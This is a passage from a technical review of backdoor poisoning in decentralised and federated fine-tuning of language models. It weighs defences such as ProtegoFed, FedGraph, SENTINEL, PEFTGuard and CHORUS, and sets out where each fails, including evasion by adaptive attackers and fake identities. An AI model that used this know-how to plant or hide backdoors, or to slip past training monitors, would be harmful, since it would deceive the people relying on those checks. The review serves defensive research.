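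In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), ten honest participants trained LoRA adapters for two 7-billion-weight models to answer questions, and a tenth of their combined training data was poisoned. With plain averaging, the trigger produced the planted answer in 93% to nearly 100% of cases, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

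The team then varied how many participants had poisoned data. Krum kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as these participants were a minority. FreqFed, which groups updates by their frequency patterns and keeps the largest group, did too. Both failed once more than half of the participants had poisoned data. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates and then applies a rule such as the median, gave little protection in either case. According to the researchers' model of training, poisoned updates also become harder to detect over time. Once the adapter has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples no longer produce large errors, so updates from affected participants look like everyone else's.

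### Filtering the examples before training

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested more rules in the hardest version of this situation, where all 25 participants had poisoned examples in their data. The standard rules were hardly better than plain averaging, which is no defence. The tests covered 16 combinations of four question sets and four kinds of backdoor. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in 13 combinations under plain averaging, 13 under the trimmed mean, and 12 under either Krum or the coordinate-wise median.

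ProtegoFed looks for poisoned examples rather than suspicious participants. Before training starts, each participant computes a separate gradient for each of its examples, using only a small part of the adapter in the model's last layer. It then uses a mathematical transform to break each gradient into frequencies. Poisoned examples tend to stand out in these frequencies because they all train the model to give the same simple response. The participant sorts its examples into groups and sends the server the average of the largest group. The server compares these averages to work out what clean examples typically look like, then sends back this pattern. Each participant keeps only the examples that resemble it. The examples never leave their owners' machines.

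The server's correction matters most to participants whose data is mostly poisoned, since their largest group is the poisoned one. In a test where 60% of participants had mostly poisoned data, the method found 11% of the poisoned examples without the correction and 99% with it.

In all 16 combinations, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. The rate also fell to zero in models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The filtering took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time. On entirely clean data, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, it also removes clean examples. For the smallest model, the published scores imply that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean.

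The method relies on participants to delete their own poisoned examples, so it can't stop someone who wants the backdoor to work. Even when 40% of participants were malicious and sent misleading averages, the honest ones found over 99% of the poisoned examples in their own data. But the malicious participants kept theirs and trained on them. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend a separate defence, such as FreqFed, against malicious updates.

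### Looking for participants who agree too closely

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with malicious participants using the observation that those who plant the same backdoor send unusually similar updates, while honest participants' updates vary with their data. Krum, by contrast, treats close agreement as a sign of honesty.

The server first measures whether two updates *u* and *v* point in the same direction:

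$$\text{similarity}=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The result is 1 for two updates that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The server links every pair of participants whose updates score above 0.8 and describes each participant by its position in the network: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else. It then looks for a group of more than half the participants in similar positions and ignores the updates from the rest. In one published example, four malicious participants were each linked to the other three, while the six honest ones had no links.

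The tests used ten participants, up to four of them malicious, and three models with about 7 billion weights. In one series of tests with a Llama model, FedGraph identified 95.5% of the malicious updates and wrongly rejected 2.3% of the honest ones. FreqFed and another existing defence, FLAME, each identified less than a quarter of the malicious updates and rejected about half of the honest ones. With 50 participants, FedGraph made each round about 20% longer. Its computation grows with the number of pairs of updates, as Krum's does.

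According to the paper's summary, FedGraph consistently keeps the backdoor's success rate below 10%, but the detailed results don't fully support this. Several rates were between 10% and 21%. When the task was classifying the sentiment of sentences, 29% to 50% of answers were the attacker's choice. The rate was about the same without the trigger, so many of these were probably ordinary mistakes.

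FedGraph is also weaker when fewer participants are malicious, because there is less agreement to find. With one malicious participant in ten, it detected only 30% to 40% of the false updates. The backdoor rarely worked in that case, but it often had little effect under plain averaging too. With three in ten, results were mostly good, except for one type of backdoor where FedGraph detected 17% of the false updates. That backdoor worked 34% of the time, compared with 31% under plain averaging.

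It is also unclear how well these results carry over to useful models. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 353 for the model trained with FedGraph and more than 100,000 for the others. A perplexity of 353 means the model predicted the next token about as well as a random guess among 353 equally likely tokens, which is very poor for a model of this size.

FedGraph needs a trusted server that sees every update and a majority of honest participants. In an open network, one person could create enough identities to form the majority, and the server would then reject the honest updates as outliers.

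## Fine-tuning when each machine holds only some layers

The rules for combining updates need several versions of the same weights. With only one version, a rule such as the median returns it unchanged, even if it is false. This can happen when a model is split into stages. *Position*, the 2024 paper on the robustness of pipeline training, notes that most people who start such a run have the resources for only one pipeline, so each stage has one node.

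Errors also spread differently. False activations pass through all the later stages and distort the loss, which makes the returning gradients wrong too, so honest nodes throughout the chain train on them. A false gradient affects only the stages before the node that sent it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) reviewed the robust methods for training with full copies of a model and concluded that they "do not generalize to sharded training".

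Anyone with the published weights can still recompute a stage's output in Petals, because the hosted layers never change. In the systems below, each node trains its own layers, so the published weights are out of date after the first training step.

### Recomputing the previous stage

The 2024 paper's answer is to give each node a copy of the layers before its own. In a pipeline of six stages, the fourth node holds stage 4 and a copy of stage 3, and checks the third node's work like this:

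1. The third node sends the fourth both the input it received and the output it computed.
2. The fourth node runs its copy of stage 3 on that input and compares the result with the output.
3. The second node also sends its output directly to the fourth. This shows whether the third node really used the input it reported.
4. If either comparison fails, the fourth node alerts whoever started the training.

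The same checks run in reverse for gradients.

An alert could mean that the third node sent a false output, that the fourth made a false accusation, or that the second sent different numbers to each of them. If a trusted central server relays all the data, it can rule out the second node but can't tell which of the other two is at fault. The server therefore bypasses both for that step and passes the second node's output straight to the fifth. Training continues without a restart, and the bypassed layers keep their old weights.

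*Position* states that this detects false results with 100% probability. That figure comes from a logical argument, and the experiments didn't test detection separately. The argument assumes that the first and last stages are trustworthy and that only one of the others is malicious. If the same person ran stages 3 and 4, that person could keep stage 4 from raising the alert. The argument also assumes that results match exactly, but the test machines had four types of GPU, so in practice the check would need a tolerance.

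To test how well training recovers, the researchers fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion weights on six machines. For the largest, a version of BLOOM, false activations raised perplexity on scientific abstracts from 59 to 818, and the defence brought it down to 28. Oddly, the disturbed run ended up better than the undisturbed one. The researchers suspect that the undisturbed model had overfitted, meaning it had learned its training texts too closely, and that skipping layers reduced this. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of how much skipping layers would harm a well-tuned run.

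Duplicating the work roughly doubles the computation, and each node needs memory for two stages. *SENTINEL* gives a comparison it calls conceptual, in which throughput is 6,483 tokens per second with duplication and 12,966 without.

### How SENTINEL monitors a stage

SENTINEL avoids the duplication by checking whether results look normal. It needs several workers per stage, each training on different text, so their activations can't be compared number for number. Instead, trusted verifier nodes between the stages compare each worker with a running average:

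1. For the first part of training, usually 1,000 steps, only honest workers take part. The verifiers use this warm-up to learn what normal activations and gradients look like.
2. At each step *t*, a verifier updates its average *m* for the stage from the results *h* of the stage's *d* workers:

$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d}h_t^{(r)}.$$

With β at 0.9, the newest results count for a tenth of the average. The verifier keeps a second average for gradients, usually with β at 0.8.

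3. It measures how far each new result is from the average in four ways. These are the mean absolute difference, the squared difference after rescaling both lists to the same mean and spread, the share of numbers with the opposite sign, and a comparison of how the values are distributed.
4. It compares each distance Γ with those of recent honest results. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of those distances fall, it flags the worker when

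$$|\Gamma-q_2|\ge k\,(q_3-q_1).$$

Suppose the three values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and *k* is 1.5. The verifier then flags any distance of 1.3 or more, and any of 0.7 or less, because a result can also be suspiciously close to the average. It keeps adjusting *k* to hold the false alarm rate at a chosen level, such as 1%.

5. It leaves flagged results out of the average. A worker more than a hundred times over the limit is banned at once, and others after five violations. A hundred clean steps in a row cancel one violation.

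A false activation could also cause verifiers to flag honest workers later in the pipeline. So when a verifier flags a worker, it signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies in the same batch. During the backward pass, the affected workers receive the stored average gradient instead of the one computed for that batch, so they don't train on the effects of the false activation.

Much of the method's accuracy comes from the running average. For one kind of false activation, the developers also tried comparing workers with only the current step's average. Training then largely failed, and 77% of the accused workers were honest. With the running average, every accusation was correct.

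### What it caught and missed

In most tests, the developers trained a Llama 3 model with 0.6 billion weights, split into 16 stages of one layer each, with eight workers per stage. They simulated these 128 workers on a few servers. In the first series of tests, a quarter of the workers were dishonest in each stage that volunteers could hold.

An undisturbed run reached a loss of 3.82 on new text (a perplexity of about 46). Without verification, the most harmful false activations raised the loss to 11.76 (a perplexity of about 128,000). That perplexity is roughly the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, so the model was no better than guessing at random. SENTINEL caught every dishonest worker for 11 of the 12 kinds of false activation and 92% of them for the other, and the loss stayed within 0.03 of the undisturbed run.

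False gradients were harder to detect. SENTINEL completely missed four of the 12 kinds, and the loss in those runs was between 3.89 and 3.99. The developers argue that undetected workers do limited harm, which is true compared with a failed run. But a loss of 3.99 means a perplexity of 54 instead of 46, and the loss was about the same with no verification.

A theorem in the paper says that undetected workers can move the result of training only by an amount proportional to the threshold τ. It relies on the condition

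$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\tau}{L(1+\gamma)},$$

where ε is the size of the false change, γ the share of dishonest workers in the stage, and *L* a limit on how strongly the distance measure reacts to a change. The derivation shows that any change this small will pass. It doesn't by itself show that larger ones will be caught, which is what the theorem needs. The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold, while SENTINEL keeps adjusting its own.

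Other tests mixed different kinds of false results:

| Test | Dishonest workers caught | Accused workers who were dishonest | Loss, with undisturbed run in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, 128 workers, 5,000 steps | 92% | 84% | 3.83 (3.82) |
| The same model, 30,000 steps | 86% | 76% | 3.36 (3.35) |
| 4 billion weights, 176 workers, activations only | 69% | 95% | 3.71 (3.67) |
| 0.6 billion weights on 128 separate cloud machines | 67% | 100% | not given as a figure |

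In the first row, three of the eight workers in each untrusted stage were dishonest. The percentages mean that 36 of the 39 dishonest workers were caught and 7 of the 65 honest ones were accused. A volunteer network that banned accused workers would lose about a tenth of its honest members in those stages.

The settings don't always carry over to another model. With 1.2 billion weights and 64 workers, SENTINEL caught every worker who sent one kind of false activation, but only 37.5% of the workers it flagged were dishonest. That was also the share of dishonest workers in each untrusted stage, so flagging workers at random would have been just as accurate. SENTINEL completely missed another kind of false activation, though the loss rose by less than 0.1.

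The developers also tested SENTINEL against workers who knew how the check worked and tried to stay close to the average. It caught all of them, but this was only one strategy, and the developers warn that the method may not work against others. In most tests only some of the dishonest workers were active at once, and false alarms rose sharply when more than 60% of them acted together.

### Who has to be honest

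SENTINEL's verifiers see and can change everything that passes between stages, so a dishonest one could do more damage than any worker. The developers expect the organiser to run the verifiers. Because a verifier needs no GPU, the developers estimate it costs $0.154 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.212 for a worker. The organiser also has to run the first layer and the last two, since whoever holds them could change the training text or the loss directly.

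*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public training run in which Pluralis Research, the company that developed SENTINEL, used a similar division of roles. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped train a model with 8.6 billion weights. Contributors could hold only the middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, decided who could join, and used its own machines to average the weights of workers that held the same stage. The model came close to one trained in the ordinary way, despite 607 departures. This is good evidence that such a network can cope with unreliable machines, but it doesn't show how it would cope with dishonest ones.

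More than half of the workers in every stage must be honest, as well as the organiser. If a verifier flags more than half of a stage, it treats this as a change in the training itself and clears the flags. In nearly every case, the tests guaranteed an honest majority by fixing the number of dishonest workers per stage. A network that assigns workers at random has no such guarantee. If each worker is dishonest with probability 0.25 and there are 16 stages of eight workers, the chance that at least half of the workers in some stage are dishonest is about 86%. With 64 workers per stage, the chance falls to about one in 4,000, but that requires 1,024 workers in total.

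The developers noticed another weakness in the cloud test, where 32 verifiers each kept their own averages and sent batches to different workers. A dishonest worker that one verifier misses goes on to serve the others, and it can distort all their averages until they start accusing the honest workers in that stage.

These tests trained models from scratch, so it is also uncertain how well SENTINEL would work for fine-tuning. A short fine-tuning run could end before a 1,000-step warm-up does. An already trained model's activations may settle sooner, which would allow a shorter warm-up, but the tests don't cover this.

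Where a stage has several workers, the network still has to merge their weight updates, and SENTINEL doesn't check that step. Training still worked under mixed false results when SENTINEL was combined with Krum and Bulyan, two of the robust aggregation rules.

### A hidden behaviour from a single stage

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a participant holding one stage could plant a triggered behaviour while ordinary training measures looked normal. They also found that later safety training only partly removed the behaviour. Gensyn's summary of the study, *Backdoor in the Middle*, leaves countermeasures to future work.

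Recomputation could in principle expose such a change. An honest node's new weights are determined by its old weights, the activations and gradients it received, and the agreed training rule, so a verifier that has all of these can repeat the step and compare the weights, allowing for rounding. The published version of Verde, Gensyn's dispute system, can't do this for a model split across machines. The method in *Position* recomputes a stage's outputs. It could reveal changed weights only if the neighbour had trained its copy independently, since a copy taken from the dishonest node would contain the same change.

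Statistical monitoring is less promising. SENTINEL lists backdoors among the threats it doesn't address. If the trigger never appears in the training text, the verifiers never see the activations it would produce, and the activations for ordinary text may stay within the normal range. Gensyn also warns that this kind of detection is difficult because training measures look normal.

The published tests of *Position* and SENTINEL measured whether training still produced a model that predicts text well, and didn't include planted behaviours. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) did test for these, in networks where nodes exchange complete adapters. The receiving nodes prompted each adapter and pooled what they found. Among the dishonest node's neighbours, this reduced the backdoor's average success rate from between 48% and 63%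 to at most 2.2%, provided that most nodes in each neighbourhood were honest. A few layers can't answer a prompt on their own, so a node in a pipeline can't test its neighbour this way unless someone first puts the whole model together.

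## Detecting backdoored adapters

ProtegoFed and FedGraph are designed to keep backdoors out while a group trains an adapter together. A volunteer network also receives finished adapters from strangers, usually with no reliable record of their training. For each one, the network has to check both that it is the adapter someone approved and that the approved adapter is safe. Hashes and signatures help only with the first check.

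### What a hash or a signature settles

A reviewer who has examined an adapter can publish a hash of the file, and anyone who downloads the adapter can check that their copy has the same hash. If the reviewer also signs the hash with a private key, users can confirm who approved the file, even if they got it from a website they don't trust.

The approval should cover the base model too, because an adapter only adds to that model's weights and can behave differently on a different one. This is easy with public models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) notes that their weights have public version numbers and that anyone can verify them by hash.

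In Petals, the adapter runs on the nodes, so a client that checks the hash of its own copy still can't tell whether a node has loaded the same file. A verifier can use the hash to identify the approved adapter, but it then has to recompute the node's work with that adapter or demand a proof that the node used it.

An author can hash and sign a backdoored adapter like any other file. If a reviewer approves it by mistake, the signature ensures that every user gets the backdoor unaltered.

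### Measuring an adapter without running it

A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger could test an adapter on thousands of prompts without finding the backdoor. According to Lelle, the Hugging Face Hub hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, so testing each one this way would also be slow. Several researchers have therefore looked for traces of a backdoor in the weights.

The product *BA*, also written Δ*W*, is the entire change a LoRA adapter makes to a weight matrix. Detectors usually measure this product because many different pairs of factors give the same product. For example, doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A* leaves Δ*W* unchanged.

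Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix stretches it more in some directions than in others. A matrix's singular values, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, are the stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

triples the first number and leaves the second alone, so its singular values are 3 and 1. If *B* has 16 columns, Δ*W* has at most 16 singular values above zero, however large the matrix is.

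Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor often links a trigger to a response by a simple rule. They expect such a rule to dominate the update and concentrate it in a few directions. For each matrix they compute five measures:

- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$
- the overall size of the update, $\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$, known as the Frobenius norm
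- the largest singular value's share of the total, $\sigma_1/\sum_j\sigma_j$
- the entropy, $-\sum_j\pi_j\ln\pi_j$, where $\pi_j$ is each singular value's share of the total
- the kurtosis of the numbers in Δ*W*, which is high when a few of them are much further from the average than the rest.

An update with singular values of 4, 4, 4 and 4 has the same total, 16, as one with 13, 1, 1 and 1, but the second is more concentrated. Its largest value makes up 81% of the total, compared with 25% in the first, and its entropy is 0.69 rather than 1.39. By these measures the second update is more suspicious, though a clean adapter that learned one narrow skill might look similar.

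The detector computes the five measures for each of four attention matrices in one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights on four fifths of a set of 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, and used the rest to choose the threshold. They then tested the detector on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters. They built and tested a separate detector this way for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and all three classified every test adapter correctly.

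Detection relied mostly on combining the measures. A single measure is commonly scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random backdoored adapter above a random clean one. A perfect measure scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. Averaged over the four matrices, the best single measure scored 0.83 for Qwen, 0.98 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma, but it was a different measure for each model. A network would therefore need a new set of labelled adapters for every model family it offers.

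A perfect score on 50 clean adapters also doesn't rule out false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 5.8% of clean adapters would still have a 5% chance of clearing all 50. On a hub with 100,000 clean adapters, that rate would produce about 5,800 false alarms. The test backdoors were of the same two types used for calibration, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle a new type.

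The biggest reservation is that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume attackers don't adapt to the detector. They describe its robustness against adaptive attackers as an open problem. The method is public, so a network's operators can't assume attackers don't know about it.

### PEFTGuard and unfamiliar backdoors

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to classify adapters as clean or backdoored. The network takes an adapter's updates to the attention matrices in every layer and learns which features to use. To train and test it, the researchers built a collection of 13,300 adapters for several tasks and seven base models of up to 13 billion weights.

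When the test adapters resembled the training adapters, PEFTGuard was right 98% to 100% of the time. On adapters for classifying film reviews, the best of four older detectors was right 88% of the time, and two did no better than guessing. In one test, PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy after training on only 100 adapters.

PEFTGuard's accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar backdoors. The researchers trained it on one of four kinds and tested it on another. In eleven of the twelve pairings, it was right only 50% to 64% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The AUC was better, between 0.66 and 0.99, so PEFTGuard usually still ranked backdoored adapters above clean ones. Much of the failure must have come from the threshold, as with TOPLOC's fixed limits for activations, but a reviewer without examples of the new kind doesn't know where to move it.

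Training on three kinds at once, with some changes to the training method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. This is encouraging, but all four kinds came from the published literature, and a new one could differ more.

Adapters also vary in ways unrelated to backdoors. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters worked on three close variants of LoRA but failed on a fourth, AdaLoRA, where it ranked every backdoored adapter as less likely to be backdoored than every clean one. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier.

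Unlike the February 2026 study, Sun and colleagues tested attackers who try to evade detection, including some who could train an identical detector of their own. They conclude that evasion leaves the attacker much worse off because it damages the adapter. Their figures only partly support this. In the two tests where every altered adapter escaped detection, the hidden behaviour appeared 41% to 46% of the time instead of nearly always. In one of those tests, though, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 97%, and an adapter that works well but misbehaves on almost half of the triggered inputs is still dangerous.

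### Testing weights and behaviour on the same adapters

In May 2026 Lelle compared a weight test with a behavioural test on adapters that turn a model into a filter for labelling prompts as malicious or harmless. The smallest Qwen model in the study, with 1.5 billion weights, had four clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones.

The behavioural test adds about twenty short texts, one at a time, to the start of malicious prompts and counts how often the filter then classifies the prompt as harmless. These texts should have little effect on a clean adapter. The test flags an adapter if the average effect is too high or if one text has a much larger effect than the rest.

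This worked perfectly when some of the texts resembled the trigger, even if none contained it. Without any similar texts, the test still found 25 or 26 of the 30 backdoored adapters, depending on the measure. Three further adapters with a different trigger were also tested without similar texts. The measure based on outliers did not distinguish them from a clean adapter, but the average effect clearly flagged two of the three. A reviewer therefore has to guess roughly what a trigger might look like.

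Lelle's weight test doesn't depend on such guesses and takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. Its main measure is how much the size of the update varies between the model's matrices. It separated the clean and backdoored adapters perfectly in the smallest Qwen model, but not in the other two models:

| Base model | Behavioural test | AUC of the weight test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | flagged 30 of 30 backdoored adapters | 1.00 |
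| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | flagged 6 of 6 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | flagged 3 of 3 | 0.56 |

Some of the texts used for the behavioural results in the table were similar to the trigger. The thresholds from the smallest Qwen model worked on the other two models without adjustment.

Training an adapter starts from random numbers, and in the 7-billion-weight model the choice of those numbers affected the weight measure more than the backdoor did. None of the 19 weight measures that Lelle tried on that model had an AUC above 0.70. For Llama, four other measures perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones, but there were only three of each. A measure unrelated to backdoors would do this by chance, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. With 19 measures to choose from, one or two could easily do so.

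The four clean adapters are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate. Lelle set each threshold at the highest value among them, so none of the four could raise an alarm. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four and being wrongly flagged.

Lelle's results conflict with the idea behind the February detector. Most measures of how concentrated the singular values were did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. In the February study, the largest singular value's share scored 0.75 to 0.83. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Lelle's adapters changed more parts of each layer, so both results may be correct for their own adapters. If so, a network has no general signature of a backdoor to look for. Lelle concludes that behavioural testing is the method that carries over between models. The results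 fit this conclusion, but the evidence from the two other models comes from only nine backdoored adapters.

### CHORUS: neighbours that pool their findings

Biswas and colleagues tested CHORUS, a mechanism in which neighbouring nodes prompt each other's adapters and pool their findings, on 16 nodes with three neighbours each. In every round, each node trained its adapter on its own data, sent it to its neighbours and averaged the adapters it received with its own. The main results are for one malicious node, whose adapter made the model refuse any request that contained a trigger word.

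Averaging spreads such behaviour to nodes that never saw a poisoned example. Without a defence, the malicious node's neighbours refused 48% to 63% of triggered requests on average. In one setting, the worst-affected honest node behaved almost normally for about twelve rounds before its refusal rate reached 78%, so a node that waits for visible signs of a backdoor will notice it too late.

In CHORUS, each node examines an incoming adapter in two ways before averaging it:

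1. It shows the adapter a few example conversations. In one of them, the assistant refuses a request that contains a word the receiving node has chosen. It then makes another request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though the word isn't the attacker's trigger. All nodes that received the adapter exchange their refusal rates, and they reject it if most of the rates are above 25%.
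2. It looks for a phrase that the adapter has memorised. It makes similar requests without showing a refusal, collects the phrases that keep recurring in the answers, and pools them with those the other receivers found. For each phrase *y*, it measures how much an example containing *y* raises the probability that the adapter will produce it. It then compares this with the effect on its own adapter.

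The second test uses the ratio

$$r(y)=\frac{\Delta_{\text{received}}(y)}{\Delta_{\text{own}}(y)},$$

where Δ(*y*) is the average increase in the logarithm of the probability per token. An adapter that has memorised a phrase already gives it a high probability, so the example hardly matters. For the malicious node's refusal phrase, the increase was about 1.07 in a receiver's own adapter and −0.08 in the malicious one, a ratio of about −0.07. A node rejects an adapter if the ratio for any phrase is below 0.1.

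The ratio was at most 0.024 in 108 measurements of malicious adapters and at least 0.110 in 4,008 measurements of honest ones. The limit of 0.1 is close to the lowest honest value, so a new model or dataset might need a different limit. The comparison also requires the receiver's own adapter to be clean. If that adapter has already learned the phrase, it no longer shows what a normal response looks like.

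In one setting, the first test alone caught 90% of the malicious node's updates and the second alone caught 92%. Together they caught all of them in all four settings. With CHORUS, the neighbours refused at most 2.2% of triggered requests. They would have refused up to 1.7% even with an ideal defence that knew which node was malicious, so most of the remaining refusals were probably ordinary ones. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. AlignIns, an existing method that compares updates without running them, rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of malicious ones.

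The messages between receivers add only 404 bytes to an adapter of about 80 megabytes, but examining the adapters is slow. A run with CHORUS took 3.0 to 4.1 times as long as one without a defence. Every receiver also needs to run the whole model. A Petals client could send the test prompts through other people's nodes, but it would then have to trust those nodes to apply the right adapter.

CHORUS needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood, not just in the network as a whole. A node with three neighbours loses that majority if at least two of them are malicious. If each node is malicious with probability 0.1, independently of the others, this happens in 2.8% of neighbourhoods, or an average of 0.45 neighbourhoods in a network of 16.

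The results also cover only backdoors that make a model refuse. The first test counts refusals, and the second checks for a fixed phrase. Both might miss a backdoor that makes the model give subtly wrong advice in different words each time.

### Why no test can promise to find every backdoor

All these detectors rely on some difference between clean and backdoored adapters. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models no usable difference exists. A malicious trainer who keeps a secret key can use it to change any input slightly and get a different output, but to anyone without the key, the model looks like one that an honest trainer produced.

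"Looks like" has an exact meaning here. Let *D* be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, *h* an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\bigr|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. Any test that flags nearly all backdoored models then flags nearly all clean ones too. "Efficient" excludes tests whose running time grows out of hand as the key gets longer, so detection may be possible in principle but would take far too long.

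The proof comes in two versions. In the black-box version, the tester can only send inputs and look at outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, then for any model, the tester can't find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. Trust in a reviewer's signature on an adapter depends on the same kind of assumption. In the white-box version, the tester also sees the weights and the training data, and the proof assumes that certain problems, some of them about high-dimensional lattices, are too hard to solve. Most cryptographers believe such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

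An adapter's weights are usually public, so the relevant proofs of undetectability are the white-box ones, which cover much less than the black-box ones. The 2022 white-box proofs apply to two types of network with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that they also need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. A later proof covers language models, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which extends white-box undetectability to deep networks, even the models without a backdoor in that proof have to contain obfuscated circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) deals with modern trained networks, but its claim of undetectability is a conjecture, and its experiments cover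 only image models.

These results rule out a method that finds every backdoor in every kind of model, but they don't prove anything specific to a LoRA adapter on an ordinary language model. An adapter is a small change to weights that everyone can inspect, and the proofs don't rule out a detector that works well on such changes. The black-box result applies more directly to a Gaia node that sells answers from a private model, since its users see only the outputs.

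*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model which inputs count as triggers, a defender can use the same training procedure to learn that rule. Given as many examples as the model had, each correctly marked as a trigger or not, the defender can recover the rule about as well as the model learned it. Consistent with this, experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

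The theorem helps a reviewer less than it seems to. It assumes that the defender already has marked examples of the trigger, but a reviewer with a new adapter has none. It is about recovering the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor and from removing it. It also doesn't cover backdoors that enter a model by other routes, including those in the 2022 proofs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

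*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a partial answer to the 2022 result. The paper compares its defense to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and someone may have deliberately made your sum one of them. To add 27 and 35, you pick a random number, such as 40, and have the program calculate 27 + 40 = 67 and 35 − 40 = 95. You then have it add 67 and 95, which gives 62, the correct answer. The program never calculates 27 + 35 directly, so it doesn't matter if it gets that sum wrong. If errors on the three calculations are independent, all three are right 61% of the time. If you repeat the procedure 101 times with new random numbers, the majority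 answer is right about 99% of the time.

This works because addition has a structure that lets you work out one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for machine learning when the true answers are close to a simple function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The guarantee then holds whatever the attacker did to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence, and nobody has shown that the right continuation of a text has such a structure.

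*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a related game in which the attacker's trigger must be random. A defender with limited computing power can sometimes neutralise a backdoor more easily than it can learn the task from scratch, but defence is impossible for models complex enough to contain obfuscated programs.

The 2022 paper also discusses defences that don't depend on detecting the backdoor. One is to have the trainer prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, using random numbers it didn't choose. This suits a client who only needs somebody else's computing power, but it doesn't help with a stranger's adapter, because the adapter's author also chose the data and the method. Another is to add random noise to each input before the model processes it, which can disrupt a trigger. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes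 the input, and Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2024 that adding noise is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors.

A user can also train a suspicious adapter further and hope that the hidden behaviour fades. The results of Sun and colleagues with PEFTGuard include a test of this on a backdoored adapter that classified film reviews. Before treatment, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 96.9%. The team tried three treatments with a small set of clean reviews:

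| Treatment | Backdoor still works | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 0% | 64.6% |
| Mixing with the original model's weights, then further training | 7.2% | 96.1% |

The third treatment, fine-mixing, nearly removed the backdoor with almost no downside, judged against the 4.6% of the same inputs that gave the attacker's answer even without an attack. But the table covers only one task and one kind of backdoor, and others may be harder to remove. The 2022 paper proved that some backdoors survive further training of this kind, and Ersoy and colleagues found that safety training only partly removed theirs.

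Where it works, fine-mixing is like washing hands, because a user can apply it to every adapter without first deciding which ones are suspicious. It requires clean examples for each adapter's task and enough computing power to train. It also produces a new file, so the reviewer's hash and signature no longer match, and someone has to approve the treated adapter again.

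## Identity, payment and penalties in running networks

Banning a dishonest node removes only its current identity, and its owner can usually get another for free. Wong pointed out in *An Authentication Protocol in Web-computing* (2006) that volunteer projects often tell people apart by email or internet address. These are easy to fake, so someone who has been banned can return and keep the error rate up.

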